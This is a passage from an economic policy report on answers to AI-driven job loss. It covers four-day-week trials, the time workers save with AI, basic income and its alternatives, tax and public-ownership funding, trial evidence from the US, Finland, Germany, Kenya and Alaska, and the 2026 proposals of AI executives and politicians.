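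Schor also studied a 2022 British pilot involving 61 companies. Its organisers said that 56 of the companies planned to continue, and that revenue rose by an average of 1.4% during the trial at firms that supplied figures. British prices were rising by about 10% a year at the time, so real sales may have fallen.

In a separate six-month trial with 33 companies and more than 900 workers, businesses that provided data reported revenue 38% higher than a year earlier, according to Schawbel. A shorter week can hardly explain growth that fast, which suggests that these firms were already expanding. Some of the revenue may also have come from contracts that firms signed before the trial began.

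Firms' decisions to keep the shorter week are better evidence than the surveys, because a manager who was losing money would have a strong reason to stop. But they show only that the shorter week suited firms that chose it. According to Carry and colleagues, France's compulsory 35-hour week reduced employment by 4% before tax cuts offset the fall. This suggests that some firms there could not raise productivity enough to cover the cost.

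A new EU-funded project, Four4ALL, should show more clearly how long the benefits last and where the four-day week does not work. According to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*, the project has data on about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers, and will also study long-term adopters and failed experiments.

### What has happened to the time AI saves

If AI saves ten employees eight hours a week each, their employer can give them all a day off each week, produce 25% more, or manage with eight people. Schawbel reports that Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, expects employers to fill the time with new tasks because they cannot afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours.

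So far, AI saves most people much less than eight hours a week. In a European Central Bank survey covering 11 countries, the share of workers who used AI in their jobs rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. That would be enough to cut a 39-hour week to 36 hours with no loss of output, but almost half of workers do not use AI in their jobs. Respondents to such surveys also have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to do.

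The most detailed evidence on what workers do with the time AI saves comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025, asking how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, how much they now produced. AI reduced working time by 3.8% among those who had used it in the previous week, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Workers who saved more time did not produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job, such as longer breaks.

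The measure of working time excluded breaks and idle time, so these workers were not necessarily going home earlier. They may have been getting a small part of a shorter week without their employers' agreement. However, people's estimates of both time and output are rough, and errors in either could hide a link between them. AI has also become far more capable since the survey.

Little of the productivity gain from AI has reached workers as pay. According to Futurism, a Danish study of 25,000 workers found that AI users saved about 3% of their time and received only 3–7% of the resulting productivity gain as higher earnings. At those rates, someone earning $50,000 would get a raise of roughly $45 to $105 a year.

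There is little sign that European firms have used the time AI saves to cut staff. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) found that firms that use AI heavily tend to be hiring. This may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI. In the United States, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some industries.

The time savings are also uneven across industries. By mid-2026, AI was saving 3–4% of working hours in American information industries but only about 1% in hospitality, according to survey data presented by Poleg. The Sanders–Takano bill would do little to turn the larger savings into time off, because American overtime law exempts many salaried professionals, including programmers. The law covers most hotel and restaurant staff, but their employers have gained much less from AI to help pay for a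 shorter week.

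## Basic income as a response to automation

Under a basic income, the government would pay every individual regardless of work or wealth. This would reach people who have lost a job and graduates who have never found one, whereas a shorter week at full pay helps only people who have a job. No country has adopted a basic income permanently, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), but the heads of several AI companies now recommend one or something similar.

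Supporters claim that a basic income protects people who lose work, keeps up spending when wages fall, and stops firms from replacing too many workers. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### Basic income and its alternatives

A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum income and pays less as a person earns more. Unemployment benefit supports people who have lost a job for a limited time while they look for another. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A capital dividend gives everyone a share of the returns on publicly owned assets, so it rises and falls with those returns.

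The table shows what four people would receive in a year, ignoring taxes. The basic income is $1,000 a month. The negative income tax pays $12,000 to someone with no earnings and 20 cents less for each dollar earned. Unemployment benefit is half of the old pay for six months, and wage insurance covers half of the lost pay.

| | Still earns $50,000 | Lost a $50,000 job, no work all year | Lost it, now earns $37,500 | Graduate, never hired |
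|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Negative income tax | $2,000 | $12,000 | $4,500 | $12,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | $0 | $12,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Wage insurance | $0 | $0 | $6,250 | $0 |

A worker who loses a quarter of their pay, as in the Pennsylvania study, would recover nearly all of that loss from the basic income. Someone who finds no work would get less than a quarter of their old pay. A graduate who has not yet found a job gets nothing from unemployment benefit or wage insurance, which matters if AI mainly reduces hiring.

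Wage insurance is far cheaper, at $6.25 billion a year for every million workers who now earn $37,500. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence for it promising. The best American evidence comes from a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which offered wage insurance only to workers aged 50 or over. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of that age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. But wage insurance only helps people who can find another job.

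### Why it does not change how much firms automate

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a basic income does not change firms' decisions. Suppose the seven firms, which each start with 100 workers, pay each worker $50,000 a year. A basic income of $12,000 is then 0.24 in the model's units. The government pays it to all 700 workers, employed or not, with money from outside the industry. The workers spend half of it on the industry's product, which adds 84 units to total sales, or 12 for each firm.

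A firm receives this 12 whether it automates everything or nothing. Its profit rises from 99.0 to 111.0 if all the firms automate 35% of their tasks, and from 94.5 to 106.5 if they all automate 65%. Using AI for one more task still saves the firm 0.70 and costs it 0.05 in lost sales, so it still automates 65% of its tasks.

If the government instead pays the same 0.24 only to displaced workers, who already recover 30% of their lost pay, their income replacement rate rises to 54%. Each automated task then removes 0.23 of demand instead of 0.35. The jointly best automation rate rises from 35% to 47%, while the rate firms choose rises from 65% to about 67%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20 because each layoff does less damage to other firms, even though firms automate slightly more.

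A basic income could even widen the gap slightly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that it raises profits, which may attract new firms, and the gap grows with the number of firms. They limit their result to the design they model, an unconditional payment funded from general revenue.

How the government funds a basic income can change its effect on total spending. If a 20% income tax pays for it, a worker whose pay drops from $50,000 to $15,000 also owes $7,000 less in tax. The worker's spendable income falls by $28,000 instead of $35,000, much as if the government had sent aid to displaced workers. But the government loses $7,000 in revenue. Total spending holds up better if the government borrows to replace that money than if it raises other people's taxes, because those people will then spend less.

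In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the campaigner Scott Santens makes a different objection, arguing that people with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a good job, all of which raise the income replacement rate. He may be right, since the model doesn't include this effect, but he also expects recipients to demand better pay. In the seven-firm example, a 5% rise in wages would increase the saving from AI to 0.75 per task, and firms would automate 70% of their tasks instead of 65%.

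### Gross cost and net cost

The United States had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population*. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026) puts federal revenue for the year to September 2026 at $5.40 trillion and spending at $7.40 trillion. The basic income would cost the equivalent of 60% of that revenue, or about 10% of GDP. If the government borrowed the whole amount, its deficit would rise from 6% of GDP to about 16%.

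This gross cost overstates how much money would move between people, because most taxpayers would also receive the payment. In the table, five people together fund their own basic income through a 20% income tax.

| Income | Basic income | Tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
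| $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but only $24,000 moves from the two richest people to the other three. The negative income tax described above would give those three the same amounts, funded by a 20% tax on income above $60,000. Its gross cost would be less than half as large, but each person would end up with the same income under either scheme.

The net cost can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much the reward for working falls. Under either scheme, all five people keep 20 cents less of every extra dollar they earn. For the country as a whole, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* puts personal income at about 80% of American GDP and consumption at about two-thirds. On these rough figures, a payment worth 10% of GDP would need an extra tax of about 13% on all personal income, or 15% on everything people buy. With the tax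 on purchases, $1,000 a month would buy only about $870 worth of goods at today's prices.

Existing taxes already equal about 31% of personal income, so the income tax option would bring the total to roughly 44%. Ending some current benefits would lower that figure, but some of the poorest people would then gain much less than $12,000.

### Whether it keeps up spending

The basic income raises total spending if the people who gain from it spend more of each dollar than the people who pay for it. If the three poorer people spend 90% of what they gain and the two richer ones cut their spending by 50% of what they lose, the $24,000 transfer adds $9,600 to spending. That would help in a slump, but with inflation as high as it is now, the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates to offset it.

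A basic income is also poorly suited to fighting a sudden slump because, unlike spending on unemployment benefits, it does not grow when people lose their jobs. The case for it is stronger if wages shrink permanently. The futurist Martin Ford argues that if jobs no longer give consumers their purchasing power, it will have to come from another source (reported in Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*).

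### Paying for it when wages shrink

If AI takes over much of the work, taxes on wages will bring in a smaller share of national income just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise. The limit exists because people work less when the tax is higher. As a share of output, it is

(1 − a)/(1 + e(1 − a))

where a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and e measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax. The figures below use an e of 0.5.

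| Share of income going to capital | Highest possible labour tax revenue, share of output |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% |

No government would want to reach these limits. In the top row, reaching the limit takes a tax rate of 77%. In the bottom row, even the highest possible revenue would not quite cover the basic income, leaving nothing for schools or pensions.

Korinek and Lockwood note that a smaller share of output can still be a larger sum of money. If output tripled, $12,000 for each adult would cost a little over 3% of GDP instead of 10%. A shift of this size is far from certain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats job displacement and a higher capital share as two of several possible changes, alongside faster productivity growth and greater inequality.

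Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages decline. People who live on wealth would pay such a tax, and it is less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on investment income. Suppose someone can earn 5% by investing for a year. With a constant 25% tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. A 40% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 3%. However, people can evade consumption taxes, or avoid them by doing more for themselves at home. A sudden increase would also reduce what retired people can buy with savings they have already paid tax on.

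Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily. Rents here are profits beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, such as those of a company with few competitors. Taxing them does not discourage useful investment, though tax officials would struggle to tell them apart from the reward for taking a risk. If AI systems one day reinvested most of what they produced, a tax on sales to consumers would miss that output. In their simplest model, the recommended tax for that case is about 4% a year on the AI systems' capital.

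*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI must become for its profits to pay for a basic income of 11% of GDP without new taxes. In the model, the threshold is five to six times the productivity of existing automation, assuming that no new jobs appear. The estimate depends on how much of the profits the government collects.

Many countries could not collect much tax on AI profits, because the companies that earn them are abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses Britain as its example. If AI replaces British analysts, the government loses their income tax while OpenAI or Anthropic records the profit elsewhere. In the simulation, the government therefore pays for benefits with a levy on digital services and a tax on payments that leave the country.

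### Owning the capital

A government could instead own part of the companies and pay out the returns. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the main proposals by who controls the assets. Under a basic income, private owners keep the assets and the state taxes the proceeds. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state controls the assets as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own shares, so their dividends continue even if a company moves abroad.

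Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as a form of insurance. If AI makes companies much more profitable while wages fall, the dividends grow when people need them most. If AI disappoints, the dividends stay small, but more people still have their wages.

The difficulty is building a large enough fund. The fund would need $81 trillion, about two and a half times GDP, to pay every American adult $12,000 a year from a 4% annual return. Santens suggests requiring public companies to give a national fund new shares worth about 1.5% of their stock every year. After ten years, the fund would own about 14% of each company. If those companies were worth $70 trillion, a 4% return would give each adult roughly $1,400 a year. Existing shareholders, including workers with retirement savings, would bear the cost.

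### What the trials found

| Place and period | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | No clear change |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 6 more days of work in the second year |
| Kenya, from 2014 | Over 10,500 poor households | About $1,000 once | Local economy grew |
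| Kenya, from 2018 | About 23,000 people | $22.50 a month, or a lump sum | No overall fall, more self-employment |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Usually $1,000–2,000 a year | No change in employment, more part-time work |

The American trial, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, is the most useful for judging a payment of $1,000 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. A lottery assigned people to the two groups. About 58% of the participants had jobs, according to ACF, the US government's agency for children and families. In the July 2024 version of the results, recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

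The trial counts against Santens's argument that a basic income leads people to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, and their estimates rule out even a small improvement. Recipients were no more likely to complete a degree, though younger ones may have studied more. But few recipients were skilled workers who had just lost their jobs to automation, and such workers might use the money differently. OpenResearch stresses that cash alone cannot fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

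Germany's pilot gave money to 122 people aged 21 to 40 on middle incomes and compared them with 1,580 others. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week throughout. Recipients saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. However, with so few recipients, the study could easily have missed a small change in hours.

In Finland's experiment, the payment replaced basic unemployment benefit, and recipients could keep it if they found work. Their employment hardly changed in the first year. In the second year they worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the payment may not explain the difference. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is mostly critical of basic income in her post *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), but she doubts that the Finnish experiment was a complete failure, because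 recipients reported better well-being.

The Kenyan studies measured the effect of payments on people who did not receive them, which the other studies could not do. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied payments from the charity GiveDirectly to poor households across 653 villages. The payments were worth over 15% of the area's annual output. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, households outside the programme also spent more, and prices rose by only about 0.1%.

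In a later study, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compared villages where adults would receive monthly payments for 12 years with villages where the payments would last two years. By the end of the second year, both groups had received the same amount, but people who expected ten more years of payments had started more businesses.

Alaska pays its dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted combination of similar states. They found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less while extra spending created jobs for others.

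### What the trials leave out

In all these trials, the money came from outside the group that received it. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received in the American trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. The trials tested whether people work less when they have more money, but a national scheme would also tax their earnings, giving them a second reason to work less that the trials did not test.

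The large gain to Kenya's local economy also depended on money from abroad, which let villagers spend more without anyone nearby having to spend less. Many local businesses could serve more customers without much more labour or equipment. An American basic income would leave taxpayers with less to spend, and in an economy short of workers, extra demand would raise prices more than it did in Kenya.

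Short trials probably understate how much people would cut back on work if the payments were permanent. Someone with three years of support has good reason to keep a job they will need in the fourth. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but it is too small to live on. Neither the trials nor the dividend can show how employers would set wages, or landlords rents, if every adult in the country received $1,000 a month.

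The trials also took place where people could find jobs. If AI left far fewer jobs than people who wanted them, someone who cut their hours might make room for another worker, and less output would be lost. Korinek and Lockwood similarly conclude that discouraging work harms society less as labour becomes less important to production. A 4% or 5% fall in hours is a real loss in today's economy but would hardly matter in one where machines did nearly everything. But paying for the scheme out of wages would be much harder in that economy.

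### Work, status and bargaining power

A job gives people structure, company and the respect of others as well as money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) notes that research on AI and employment rarely measures how displacement affects well-being. The American trial gives some reason for caution, since recipients felt better in the first year but no better than the comparison group after that. The German and Finnish results are more encouraging, but most of the German recipients kept their jobs, so their satisfaction doesn't show how people would feel without work.

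A government could respond by paying people only if they work. Korinek and Juelfs think this makes sense only where work benefits others, for example by making society more stable, or where people underestimate how much it benefits them. Otherwise, people who enjoy working can do so without that condition. In the long run, they would prefer society to find other ways of providing purpose and company. That would be easier for someone who has time to prepare than for a claims handler who has just lost their job after thirty years.

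According to IZA, a labour economics institute, some researchers worry that a basic income would also weaken the incentive to study. The American trial found no sign of this, but a permanent income might have a different effect on a teenager deciding whether to train for a profession.

Supporters say a basic income strengthens workers' bargaining power, because people who can pay the rent without a job can refuse a bad one. The campaign AI Pledge for Humanity makes this argument, among others. The argument is plausible for jobs that still need people, but less so where AI can do the work almost as cheaply.

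Bryson worries that people living on a basic income would have less power over the government. She argues that workers have some security because others depend on them, whereas a government that can no longer afford a basic income can cut it off. A strike also works only if someone needs the strikers' labour. Trammell and Ho reply that every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But most workers expect to grow old, which gives them a reason to support pensions. They may be less willing to support payments to people whom machines have replaced.

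Owning capital might protect people better than a promise of payments. Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version in which citizens could physically switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers withhold labour in a strike. They use it to show how far control over capital could go, and warn of immense risks if a government implemented it badly.

### Proposals in 2026

Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would start with milder measures, namely wage insurance and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a basic income, which taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund. Anthropic's policy framework for the United States likewise considers a broken link between work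 and income only at its highest level of disruption. Starting with milder measures fits the evidence so far, although a tax incentive for keeping staff would not help people whom firms never hire.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has shifted his support from cash payments towards shared ownership. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he said in May that fixed payments alone would not be enough, and that he now favours public wealth funds or a share of computing power for everyone. The writer Nicolle Weeks reports that an OpenAI policy paper from April also calls for higher capital gains taxes and taxes on "automated labor", but that the company's leaders fund opposition to some of the policies in the paper. Futurism objects that such a wealth fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. A fund that owned shares in every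 industry would reduce that risk.

Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and says work could become optional within 10 to 20 years. This would require extraordinary growth: if the government paid out 10% of GDP, output would have to grow tenfold for each adult to receive $120,000 a year. All three men run companies that sell AI, so they have an interest in policies that let firms replace workers and compensate them later. But Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would tax their own companies or investors.

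A British minister, Jason Stockwood, has called for a basic income to cushion AI job losses (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested one for the same purpose, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said the question deserves serious consideration (Mureithi, 2026, *AI, the Future of Work*). The head of Germany's employment agency, however, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. If she is right, most displaced workers will need retraining and help with a temporary loss of pay, which would cost a government far less than a basic income.
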